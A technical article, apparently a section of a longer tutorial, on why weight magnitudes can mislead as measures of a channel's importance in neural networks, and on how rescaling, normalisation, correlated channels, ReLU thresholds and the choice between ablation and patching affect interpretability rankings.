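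Ye and colleagues point out that a large coefficient in a regularised linear regression indicates an informative variable only if the variables were first put on a common scale. Height in metres, for example, needs a coefficient a thousand times larger than height in millimetres to have the same effect. A network's channels have no common scale unless something in its design or training provides one. According to *Wanda++* (2025), the scales can differ a great deal in language models, which is why *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) multiplies each weight's magnitude by the norm of its input activations.

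### Rescaling a channel

In networks with ReLUs, the scale of a channel is partly arbitrary because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $c$. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its activations by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this, so the network still computes the same function. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, call two networks that differ only by such steps rescaling equivalent.

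Rescaling a channel can change its rank by weight even though its effect stays the same. Suppose a unit has two input channels with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling the first channel by 10 changes its weight to 0.08 and its standard deviation to 10. Its effect is still 0.8, but it now ranks below the second. Since each channel can have its own factor $c$, any ranking of the unit's input channels by weight occurs in some equivalent network, as long as none of the weights is zero. Rescaling the unit itself does not affect the order, because it multiplies all the unit's incoming weights by the same number.

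The product $|w_i|\sigma_i$ stays the same under rescaling because the factors cancel. Choosing $c=1/\sigma_i$ for each channel gives an equivalent network in which every channel has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of $w_i\sigma_i$, so ranking channels by $|w_i|\sigma_i$ is the same as ranking them by weight magnitude in that network.

Asiaee rescaled each unit in the last layer before the output by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 in two trained image classifiers, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-56. The rescaled networks' outputs matched the originals to within 0.00001. Asiaee then used each score to select half of the units in the original and in the rescaled network. Two random halves have an expected Jaccard index of about a third, since they share about a quarter of the units and cover three quarters between them. Selection by weight magnitude gave 0.36 in the small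 network and 0.35 in ResNet-56, about what chance would predict, and 0.38 and 0.36 with factors between 0.1 and 10. Ranking by variance alone did about as badly, while the score that combines variance and weights selected the same units every time.

This shows what could happen to a weight ranking, but how much it matters in practice depends on the scales that training produces. Gradient descent treats equivalent networks differently. A network computes the same function if a channel's incoming weights are made 10 times larger and its outgoing weights 10 times smaller. But the gradient with respect to the incoming weights becomes 10 times smaller, so their relative change in one step is 100 times smaller. The relative change in the outgoing weights is 100 times larger. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a general version of this for ReLU networks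 of any depth without normalisation layers.

Badly scaled networks also train poorly. Neyshabur and colleagues took networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units and picked 2,000 hidden units at random. They multiplied each unit's incoming weights by a random factor, typically around 10, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. Standard gradient descent did considerably worse from this starting point on all four of their image datasets, and in many cases the errors were too large to fit on their plots. A network that trained well therefore probably did not start with wildly uneven scales.

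Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, also limits the freedom to rescale channels. Let $U$ be the L2 norm of a channel's incoming weights and bias, and $V$ that of its outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $c$ makes the penalty on them $c^2U^2+V^2/c^2$, which is smallest when the rescaled norms are equal. Rescaling does not affect the rest of the training objective, so in a ReLU network that has fully converged under weight decay, each channel's incoming and outgoing norms should be equal. Channels with large outgoing weights then have large incoming weights too, and tend to have large activations. This helps the weight ranking, because the two factors in $|w_i|\sigma_i$ tend to rise together. The argument assumes no normalisation layers, but most modern networks have them.

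### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation, the usual kind in image networks, standardises a channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over a batch of images. It then multiplies the result by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$. With the ReLU, the channel's activation is

$$a=\max\{0,\ \gamma\cdot\mathrm{BN}(w*x)+\beta\}.$$

Multiplying the incoming weights $w$ by 10 now changes nothing, because the standardisation divides the factor out. The network can therefore compute the same function with weights of almost any size, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the norm of a filter's incoming weights is not a sound measure of its importance in such a network.

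The channel can now be rescaled through $\gamma$ and $\beta$ instead. Multiplying both by 10 and dividing the channel's outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, so ranking a later unit's input channels by weight magnitude is as arbitrary as before. Batch normalisation in the later unit does not help either, because it divides the contributions of all the channels by the same number.

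Batch normalisation lets us estimate a channel's scale from the trained parameters, because the channel's standard deviation before the ReLU is about $|\gamma|$ on the training data. If its values are normally distributed and $\beta=0$, the ReLU reduces this to $0.58|\gamma|$, so ranking channels by $|w_i\gamma_i|$ would approximate the ranking by effect without running the network. Differences in $\beta$ can make the approximation much less accurate. With $\beta=-2|\gamma|$, a channel is active on only about 2% of inputs, and its standard deviation after the ReLU is about $0.08|\gamma|$, seven or eight times smaller than with $\beta=0$.

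Ye and colleagues measure a channel's importance by $\gamma$ alone, which again leaves out the outgoing weights. Their procedure shows why this measure needs care. Before training with a penalty on $\gamma$, they multiply $\gamma$ by a constant and divide the next layer's weights by the same constant, which changes how fast each trains.

Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU in place of ReLU. Multiplying the input of a GELU by 10 does not multiply its output by 10, so exact rescaling is impossible. Language models also use layer normalisation, which divides all the values for one word by a shared number. Rescaling a single channel that feeds such a layer would change that number, and therefore every other channel. Neither smooth functions nor layer normalisation gives the channels equal standard deviations, so the weights of two channels are still not directly comparable.

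### Heavy connections behind light ones

In deeper circuits, a large weight can matter little if a later weight on the same path is small. Suppose channel $P$ feeds channel $Q$ with a weight of 5, and $Q$ feeds the unit with a weight of 0.01. Channel $R$ feeds channel $S$ with a weight of 0.5, and $S$ feeds the unit with another 0.5. While $Q$ and $S$ are active, a change of 1 in $P$ changes the unit's input by $5\times0.01=0.05$, and a change of 1 in $R$ changes it by $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. A researcher who keeps the three largest of the four weights drops the 0.01, so the largest weight no longer connects to the unit. Hamblin and colleagues give a case like this as their reason for scoring connections with gradients, since the gradient from the unit reaches the large weight only through the small one.

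Rescaling can produce this arrangement or remove it. Dividing $Q$'s incoming weight by about 22.4 and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same number makes both weights 0.22 without changing the network's function or the product along the path, which is 0.05.

Neyshabur and colleagues use such products to define a measure that does not depend on scale. They multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, and take a norm over all the paths. The image classifier ResNet18 has around $10^{53}$ such paths, by the count in *Path-conditioned training* (2026). The norm still takes little compute, because a single pass through the network can add up the products for all of them, layer by layer.

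Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, turn this into a score for individual weights. The path-magnitude of a weight $\theta_e$ is the sum, over every path $p$ that includes it, of the absolute product of the weights on the path:

$$\text{Path-Mag}(e)=\sum_{p\,\ni\,e}\ \prod_{e'\in p}|\theta_{e'}|.$$

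If every path ends at the unit, both connections in the $P$–$Q$ chain have a path-magnitude of 0.05, and both in the $R$–$S$ chain have 0.25. The heavy connection therefore scores the same as the light one that follows it. The researchers also prove that removing a set of weights changes the network's output by at most the sum of their path-magnitudes, multiplied by the larger of 1 and the largest input value. This is a worst-case bound, since it assumes that every path is active and no two paths cancel.

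They compared the path-magnitude score with weight magnitude on a ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used each measure to choose which weights to remove, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. Accuracy was 67.7% for the whole network and, with 80% of the weights removed, 66.5% for magnitude and 66.0% for path-magnitude. They then repeated the test after multiplying channels by factors drawn at random from 1, 128 and 4,096 and adjusting the following layers to compensate. Pruning by path-magnitude removed the same weights as before, but accuracy after pruning by magnitude fell to 15.8%. With only 10% of the weights removed, the rescaling made almost no difference (68.8% against 69.0%).

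The first comparison, made without artificial rescaling, matters more for someone who studies an ordinary trained network. The score that corrects for scale did no better than magnitude at any level of pruning, which suggests that this network's own scales were not very uneven. But retraining may have hidden some of the difference, because it lets a network recover from a poor selection, and a circuit is not retrained after its parts are selected.

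*Lookahead* (2020) shows that removing the smallest weights is the best way to limit the change in a single layer, and proposes a score that limits the change across several consecutive layers. Using this score instead of weight magnitude made little difference when 5% to 12% of the weights remained, but it cut the error from 59.7% to 51.8% when 1.3% remained. One explanation is that severe pruning removes many of the small weights that larger ones depend on. The same could happen in a circuit that keeps a very small fraction of its kernels.

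### Patterns within a kernel

A kernel has several weights, and its effect depends on how the activations beneath them vary together. Take a kernel with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, on an activation map whose values have a variance of 1 and whose neighbouring values have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the kernel's contribution is

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2r\,w_1w_2.$$

With $r=0.9$, the output of the kernel $(1,1)$ has variance $1+1+1.8=3.8$, while the output of $(1,-1)$ has variance $1+1-1.8=0.2$. Every weight score from the previous section is the same for both kernels, but the typical effect of the first is more than four times that of the second (1.95 against 0.45). The second has less effect because it responds only to differences between neighbours, which are usually small on this map.

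The same holds for larger kernels. If every pair of positions has a correlation of $r$, the variance of the contribution is

$$(1-r)\sum_k w_k^2+r\Big(\sum_k w_k\Big)^2.$$

When the positions are uncorrelated, only the sum of squares matters, so the L2 norm is exactly the right measure and the other scores approximate it. When the correlation is high, the signed sum matters most. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel with 1s on the left, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right has a sum of squares of 6, as does a kernel with six 1s and three 0s. But with $r=0.9$, their variances are 0.6 and 33.

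In a real activation map, correlation usually falls with distance, so these figures are too extreme for a large kernel. But wherever nearby activations tend to agree, a weight score still overstates the effect of kernels that compare one side of a patch with the other, and understates the effect of kernels with a single sign. The kernels of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors are of the first kind, since they excite on one side and inhibit on the other. They could still have a large effect on the unit's input in the minority of images that contain a boundary between high and low frequencies. Those are the images the unit exists to detect, and an average over all images would understate the kernels' effect on them.

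### Channels that vary together

Removing two channels at once can have a smaller or larger effect than their separate effects suggest. Replacing both with their averages changes the unit's input by an amount whose variance is

$$w_1^2\sigma_1^2+w_2^2\sigma_2^2+2r\,w_1w_2\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

where $r$ is now the correlation between the two channels. Let the weights be 1 and −1, both standard deviations 1, and $r=0.95$. Removing either channel alone has a typical effect of 1. Removing both has a variance of $2-1.9=0.1$, and so a typical effect of about 0.32. A cut in the ranking that falls between two such channels does more harm than dropping both, because the channel that remains no longer has its counterweight.

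Training has a good reason to produce such pairs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes a model with two inputs, $x_1=a_1s+d_1n$ and $x_2=d_2n$, whose task is to recover the signal $s$. The other quantity, $n$, is a distractor. The second input contains nothing about the signal, but the model can use it to subtract the distractor from the first. The exact solution is

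$$s=\frac{1}{a_1}x_1-\frac{d_1}{a_1d_2}x_2.$$

If $a_1=d_1=1$ and $d_2=0.1$, the weights are 1 and −10. The weight on $x_2$ is ten times larger in magnitude, even though $x_2$ contains no information about the signal. This weight has a real effect, since without $x_2$ the output would be $s+n$ instead of $s$. But its size doesn't show that the unit detects whatever $x_2$ represents.

Such inputs are called suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes them as common in real data and gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. The paper suggests that lighting or weather could have the same role in images. A channel for overall brightness might then have a large weight to a unit unrelated to brightness.

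Correlation can also make many small channels matter together. The previous section described a unit with 190 small channels that each contribute about 0.05. If $n$ channels each have a typical effect of $e$ and their contributions have a correlation of $r$ with one another, their joint effect is

$$e\sqrt{n\,\big(1+(n-1)r\big)}.$$

A correlation of 0.1 among the 190 small channels raises their joint effect from 0.7 to 3.1. The unit's five large channels, with an effect of 1 each, have a joint effect of 2.2 if they are uncorrelated. The small channels can therefore have a larger joint effect than the large ones, and this can't be seen from the weights.

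Interactions of this kind are not rare. In the last hidden layer of the small convolutional network, Asiaee estimated the curvature of the loss with respect to the units' activations, and about 85% of it came from terms that involve two different units. These terms include interactions other than correlated activations, and a score for one unit at a time leaves all of them out. Recomputing the scores after each round of removals helped a little. Asiaee compared the reduced and original networks while replacing some of their activations with activations from other images. With half the units left, recomputing raised their agreement from 58.4% to 61.4%.

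### A ReLU that stays off

Everything above concerns the unit's input $z$. Its response is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and a change of $\Delta$ in the input changes the response by

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z+\Delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

If $z$ and $z+\Delta$ are both negative, the response stays at 0 however large $\Delta$ is. With $z=-4$, a change of 3 has no effect and a change of 5 raises the response by 1. With $z=2$, a change of −5 lowers the response by only 2.

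A large weight can overstate the importance of a channel that is active mainly when the unit is off. Suppose a strongly inhibitory channel responds to grass, and the unit's excitatory inputs are silent on most photographs with grass. The channel has a large weight and a large standard deviation, but on these photographs it only pushes an already negative input further down, so removing it does not change the unit's response. On a photograph that contains both grass and the unit's preferred object, removing the channel could change the response a lot. Whether the weight overstates the channel's importance therefore depends on how many such photographs the test set contains.

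The same issue arises in earlier layers, where a channel's signal reaches the unit only if the units in between are on. Gonon and colleagues express the output of a ReLU network exactly as a sum over paths, where a path counts on a given input only if every ReLU along it is active. Their path-magnitude score leaves this condition out, so it includes paths that may never be active on real data.

The ReLU can also make unequal contributions look equal. In the car example at the start, the windows contribute 5, the wheels contribute 3 and the bias is −6, so the response is 2. Setting the windows to zero brings the unit's input to −3, and setting the wheels to zero brings it to −1. The response falls to 0 in both cases, so removing either channel changes the response by the same amount, although the windows add more to the input.

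## Measuring a channel's effect by ablation and patching

The drop from 2 to 0 in the car example came from changing one channel's signal and computing the unit's response again. Ablation and patching are both experiments of this kind. The researcher

1. chooses a quantity to measure, such as the unit's response or the network's loss (the error that training minimises);
2. chooses a set of inputs;
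3. runs the network on each input, then runs it again with a substitute value in place of the channel's activation;
4. takes the difference between the two results and averages it over the inputs.

Positive and negative differences cancel in a plain average, so researchers who want to measure the size of the effect average absolute or squared differences instead. Choices made in the other steps can also change which channels rank highest.

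### Choosing the substitute

Zero ablation sets the channel to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, drawn at random. All three change the unit's input by $w_i(c-a_i)$, where $c$ is the substitute value, so the changes differ only in size and sign. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes them, for language models, as different doses of one intervention.

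We can calculate the typical change (its root mean square) from a channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The last two columns compare two channels with a weight of 1. The steady channel has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The rare channel, which is silent on most inputs and strong on a few, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Ablation | Typical change in the unit's input | Steady channel | Rare channel |
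|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\lvert w\rvert\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$ | 3.04 | 2.06 |
| Mean | $\lvert w\rvert\,\sigma$ | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Resample | $\sqrt2\,\lvert w\rvert\,\sigma$ | 0.71 | 2.83 |

Mean ablation gives the previous section's product of weight and deviation, and resampling gives the same ranking with every value 1.41 times larger. Zero ablation ranks the steady channel first because it also removes the constant amount that the channel adds on every input.

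Zero ablation assumes that 0 means "nothing detected". This is reasonable for a channel that has passed through a ReLU and is often 0 anyway, but less reasonable elsewhere. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless 0 is a unit's default value.

Mean ablation relies on the average activation being neutral, but that average may be a value that never occurs. Mueller repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces.

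Resampling replaces a channel's value with one that the channel really takes, but on a different input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm, which are deletion, where information about the current input is removed, and spoofing, where false information is inserted. Spoofing leads the network to treat the input as a different one, or gives it a combination of signals that never occurred in training. In tests on language models, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found incorrect content substantially more disruptive than missing content.

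Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone, so they look for the constant that does the least damage. Let $M(x)$ be the network's output, $M_A(x,a)$ its output when component $A$ has the value $a$, and $L$ a measure of the difference between two outputs. Optimal ablation uses

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

which they find by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other substitute chosen independently of the input can do less damage. A random substitute does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and none of those constants beats the best one.

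The measured effect of ablating a channel can depend on the replacement value. For example, a channel might have the value 4 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half. It feeds a ReLU unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of −3, and the unit's other channels are silent, so the response is 1 or 0. Zero and mean ablation both keep the unit off, so the response is wrong by 1 on half of the inputs. Resampling also gives a response that is wrong by 1 half of the time, so the mean squared error is 0.5 in all three cases. Replacing the channel's value with a constant 3.5 holds the response at 0.5 and reduces the error to 0.25. The remaining error arises because a constant carries no information about which kind of input the network received.

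Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage the older methods measure.

They also compared each ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a nearly identical sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation. Different ablation methods can therefore rank the same components in the same network substantially differently, and a ranking by weight could agree with one method's ranking but not another's.

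The choice of ablation method matters even more when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. With 1,000 edges kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less error than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling. Optimal ablation gives low error partly because it fits its replacement constants to the test. These constants carry no information about individual inputs, but they can supply whatever all the test inputs have in common. If every test image contains a car, a constant that keeps the car unit on will make a circuit look good even if the circuit can't detect cars.

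These results concern whole components and the network's output. If we instead measure damage as the squared error in a unit's input $z$, the best constant is the mean, so mean and optimal ablation are identical. They differ only when we measure damage after the ReLU or later layers.

### One connection or the whole channel

A weight score describes the connection between one channel and one unit. The corresponding experiment changes the signal only on that connection, so every other unit still receives the original. Many studies instead replace the channel's activation, so everything downstream receives the substitute.

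If the unit is in the next layer of a network without skip connections, both experiments change its response by the same amount, because the channel's signal has only one route to it. The results differ when the researcher measures something further downstream, such as the network's loss. Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.1 to the unit under study and 2 to a neighbouring unit. Removing the channel everywhere may raise the loss a great deal, almost entirely through the neighbour. A researcher who compares this increase with the weight of 0.1 would conclude that weights predict importance poorly, although the increase includes the channel's effect through other units.

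Removing a neuron and cutting one of its connections also give different results when the signal has several routes. In a transformer, a neuron can reach a later neuron directly and through any component in between. Suppose the direct weight is 1, and an intermediate neuron that stays active receives the same signal with a weight of 2 and passes it to the target with a weight of −0.5. The indirect route then contributes −1 for each unit of signal, which cancels the direct contribution. Removing the neuron everywhere therefore has no effect on the target, while cutting only the direct connection has an effect of 1 per unit of signal, matching the direct weight.

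Researchers isolate one route by freezing the others at their original values while they change the signal. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) freezes attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word draws on each earlier word. Replacing a model's whole internal state at one point kept 90% of its effect when these weights were frozen, so most of that effect came through other routes.

If the other components are not frozen, ablating one can change the outputs of those that come after it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works this out for an attention head and the MLP that follows it in the same layer. Removing the head changes the MLP's input and hence its output, but removing the MLP does not affect the head, which is computed first.

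### The unit's response or the network's loss

A weight into a unit can only predict what happens to that unit, so the unit's response is the fair thing to measure. Hamblin and colleagues take pruning scores designed to predict a change in the loss and replace the loss with the unit's response.

Mueller gives an example in which the choice of what to measure hid part of a circuit. An earlier study had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list after "1, 2, 3" with "4". When components were judged by their effect on the final prediction, the circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" that had no inputs. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead. The circuit now included detectors for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

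This happens because effects don't always carry through a causal chain. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder doesn't save the hiker. Similarly, a channel can affect a unit that affects the output, without the channel itself affecting the output.

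The choice of inputs matters too. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, assigns every edge $e$ of a model the average change in loss when that edge alone is ablated,

$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big],$$

where $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without the edge and $y$ is the correct answer. Sun applied this to addition problems in Gemma-2-2b, a language model with over 79,000 edges, and divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. Linking groups whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.4 put all 64 into one cluster. Raising the bar to 0.6 split them into about five. So a ranking by measured effect holds only for a given set of inputs, and even two-number addition is varied enough to change it.

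### Patching in both directions

Patching takes the substitute activation from a chosen input instead of a random one. Mueller's example uses "The manager", which a language model should follow with "is", and "The managers", which it should follow with "are". The researcher runs the model on both, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the model's prediction shifts from "is" toward "are".

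The copy can go either way. Noising puts the activation from the contrasting input into the original run and tests whether the original behaviour survives. Denoising puts the original activation into the contrasting run and tests whether the behaviour comes back. The car unit shows why the direction matters. On a photograph of a car, the windows contribute 5 and the wheels 3. On a photograph of an empty road, both contribute 0. The response depends on the bias:

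| Signals present | Unit's input with a bias of −6 | Unit's input with a bias of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows and wheels (car) | 2 (on) | 6 (on) |
| Windows only | −1 (off) | 3 (on) |
| Wheels only | −3 (off) | 1 (on) |
| Neither (road) | −6 (off) | −2 (off) |

With the bias of −6, the unit needs both channels, so noising either one turns it off and denoising only one doesn't turn it on. With the bias of −2, either channel is enough, so noising only one leaves the unit on and denoising one turns it on. Patching in only one direction and checking only whether the unit is on would therefore identify both channels as important in one unit and neither in the other. The two units have identical kernels, so ranking channels by weight gives the same order in both.

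### When patching and ablation disagree

Khemais proves that this kind of disagreement is not an accident of particular networks. The theorem concerns any quantity formed by adding up separate contributions, and a unit's input is such a sum. Take two inputs, a donor $x_A$ and a receiver $x_B$. Patching channel $i$ from the donor into the receiver changes the receiver's sum by

$$w_i\big(a_i(x_A)-a_i(x_B)\big),$$

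and setting the channel to zero on the receiver changes it by

$$-w_i\,a_i(x_B).$$

The effect of patching a channel depends on the difference between its activations on the donor and receiver inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on the receiver. Neither effect bounds the other. If the activation is 4 on both inputs, patching has no effect and ablation has an effect of $-4w_i$. If it is 4 on the donor and 0 on the receiver, patching has an effect of $4w_i$ and ablation has none. Each effect is the weight times an activation term, but the terms differ, so the same weight ranking can match one experiment well and the other badly.

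Khemais uses redundancy to build a case in which the two experiments lead to opposite conclusions. The network answers "yes" when the sum is positive. Its two components each have a weight of 1 and a value of 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver. The bias is 0, so the sum is 2 on the donor and −1 on the receiver. Patching either component raises the receiver's sum to 0.5 and changes the answer to "yes". Removing either one raises the sum to −0.5, and the answer stays "no". Patching therefore suggests that each component controls the decision, while ablation suggests that each is dispensable. The construction works for any larger number of components with a suitable bias.

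Patching and ablation can also disagree for channels after a ReLU, which can't be negative. Suppose a unit has a bias of −1 and two input channels, each with a weight of 1, that are both 0 on the receiver and 1.5 on the donor. Patching either channel into the receiver raises the sum from −1 to 0.5 and switches the unit on. Ablating either channel on the receiver changes nothing, and ablating either one on the donor lowers the sum from 2 to 0.5, so the unit stays on.

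The result depends on the type of ablation. The theorem is about zero ablation, which removes the channel's contribution. Mean ablation changes the receiver's sum by $w_i(\mu_i-a_i(x_B))$, which is equivalent to patching from an average donor, and resample ablation is equivalent to patching from a random one. With either of these, ablation and patching differ only by the difference between the donor chosen for patching and a typical donor.

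To check that such cases arise in trained networks, Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task. The model learns a list of key–value pairs from its prompt and must look up a key that appears either plainly or in a fixed disguise. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP changed the answer on 85% of pairs, and the median patch moved the decision by 1.043 times the whole difference between the two inputs. When the weights at the same place were ablated, the network still answered 57% of the receiver's inputs correctly.

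This is one artificial task in small models. The theorem also assumes that contributions add up, which becomes less accurate when components affect one another. Over 39 combinations of removed components, the stronger this interaction was, the worse the theory predicted the edited network (a rank correlation of −0.83). The direct inputs to a single unit don't interact in this way, because the unit's input is a sum. The theorem therefore applies more exactly to the channels of one unit than to the transformers in which Khemais tested it.

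Ablation and patching also gave different results in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that ablating attention head 2 had its largest effect in layer 0, while patching the same head had its largest effect in layer 6. A study that used only ablation would have placed the head's work in a different part of the network than a study that used only patching.

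### Removing one channel at a time or several

Most rankings come from removing one channel at a time and restoring it before testing the next. This method fails when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce it. For example, in the earlier network where two nodes both copy the input, removing either node alone leaves the output unchanged.

Ablating channels one at a time can miss the effect of inhibition on a ReLU unit. Suppose a unit's excitatory channels and bias add up to 3, and two inhibitory channels contribute −5 each, so the unit's input is −7. Removing either inhibitory channel raises the input to −2 and the response stays at 0, so single-channel ablation gives both inhibitors a score of 0. Removing both raises the input to 3, and the unit responds to an image that it should reject. A weight ranking would probably place both inhibitors near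 the top, and in this case it would be the better guide.

Mueller expects redundancy to be common, since engineers can remove large parts of trained networks with little loss of accuracy. But he notes that nobody had yet demonstrated full overdetermination in a large language model. When an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each cause has some measurable effect of its own.

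In a related problem, called preemption, a second cause acts only when the first is missing. Some attention heads in GPT-2 do little on the name-completion task until researchers remove the heads that normally do it; then these backup heads take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that, in the intact network, single ablation and standard scores based on local gradients can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The backup's effect appears only after the main components are removed.

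Patching single components has the same limitation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching a component includes its interactions with the rest of the model, which depend on the other components' states. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, these interactions hid the effects of some components and exaggerated those of others.

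Cumulative removal takes channels out one after another without restoring them. It can follow a ranking fixed at the start, as Hamblin and colleagues do to build their circuits, or it can measure every remaining channel again after each removal. Ranking 200 channels once takes 200 ablations per image. Ranking them again after every removal takes 200 + 199 + … + 1, or 20,100. Even then, the search can miss a pair such as the two inhibitors. Both score 0 at first, so the search may remove one early, and the other shows its effect only after that. A researcher would have to test every combination to be sure of finding them all, which isn't feasible.

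A cheaper safeguard is to test the finished set from both sides. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two such measures. Let $m(C)$ be the model's score when everything outside the circuit $C$ is mean-ablated, $m(\bar C)$ its score when the circuit itself is mean-ablated, $m(M)$ the score of the whole model and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with everything ablated. Then

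$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, faithfulness can still be 1, but completeness will also be near 1 because the copy outside the circuit still performs the computation.

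### Scores from weights and activations

A single run is enough to measure the effect of zero-ablating each channel that feeds a unit directly. The researcher stores every channel's contribution, subtracts the ablated channel's contribution from the unit's input and applies the ReLU again. When the circuit spans several layers, or when the measured quantity is the output of a large model, each ablation needs its own run. Engineers and researchers have developed several scores that need less computation in these cases.

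The simplest multiply a weight by the size of its input, as *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* does. Its method, Wanda, scores the weight from channel $i$ as

$$S_{\text{Wanda}}=|w_i|\sqrt{\sum_n a_i(x_n)^2},$$

where $n$ runs over a sample of inputs. FLAP, which removes whole neurons and attention heads, uses the variance of the channel instead. For a single unit its score is

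$$S_{\text{FLAP}}=w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a_i).$$

For a single unit, Wanda's ranking of channels matches the ranking by zero ablation, and FLAP's matches the ranking by mean ablation, both measured at the unit's input. A steady channel with a large average therefore ranks high under Wanda and low under FLAP. Neither score accounts for whether the unit is on, how channels vary together, or what happens after the unit.

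### Scores from gradients

A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Multiplying it by the size of an intended change gives an estimate of that change's effect. One backward pass, which takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs, gives the gradient of the measured quantity with respect to every activation and weight.

Hamblin and colleagues adapt two such scores to kernels. Let $f$ be the unit's response to an image, added up over its map, and let $c_{h,k}$ be the contribution of one kernel at row $h$ and column $k$ of a map with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. ActGrad multiplies activation by gradient,

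$$S_{\text{ActGrad}}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,k}\left|c_{h,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_{h,k}}\right|.$$

SNIP multiplies weight by gradient,

$$S_{\text{SNIP}}=\frac{1}{K_hK_w}\sum_{h,k}\left|w_{h,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{h,k}}\right|.$$

The scores for separate images are then added up. With one weight and one position, ActGrad and SNIP both equal $|w_ia_i|$ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. With a larger kernel they can disagree. For example, if a kernel has weights of 1 and −1 at a position where both activations are 2, its contribution is 2 − 2 = 0. Removing it changes nothing, and ActGrad gives 0. SNIP gives 2 because it takes the absolute value of each weight's term before averaging. SNIP therefore shares some of the weight score's tendency to overrate kernels that compare one side of a patch with the other. In the image networks that Hamblin and colleagues tested,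 both scores did better than weight size, and ActGrad was slightly better than SNIP in some cases.

FORCE applies SNIP repeatedly. SNIP estimates a kernel's importance in the full network, but a circuit keeps only a small part of that network. FORCE therefore removes some kernels, scores the kernels again in the reduced network, and continues with a smaller number each time until the circuit has the intended size:

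$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\text{the }\kappa_{t+1}\text{ kernels with the highest }S_{\text{SNIP}}\text{ in }\theta^{(t)},\qquad \kappa_{t+1}<\kappa_t.$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the reduced network after round $t$, and $\kappa_t$ is the number of kernels it keeps. Rescoring can reveal a channel whose effect appears only after others have been removed.

All three can be inaccurate because of the ReLU. In the car photograph, with the bias of −6, ActGrad scores the windows 5 and the wheels 3, but removing either one lowers the response by only 2. The unit with two strong inhibitors is off, so its gradient is 0 and every channel scores 0, including the two inhibitors that keep it off. Summing over many images helps only if the unit is on in some of them.

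### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

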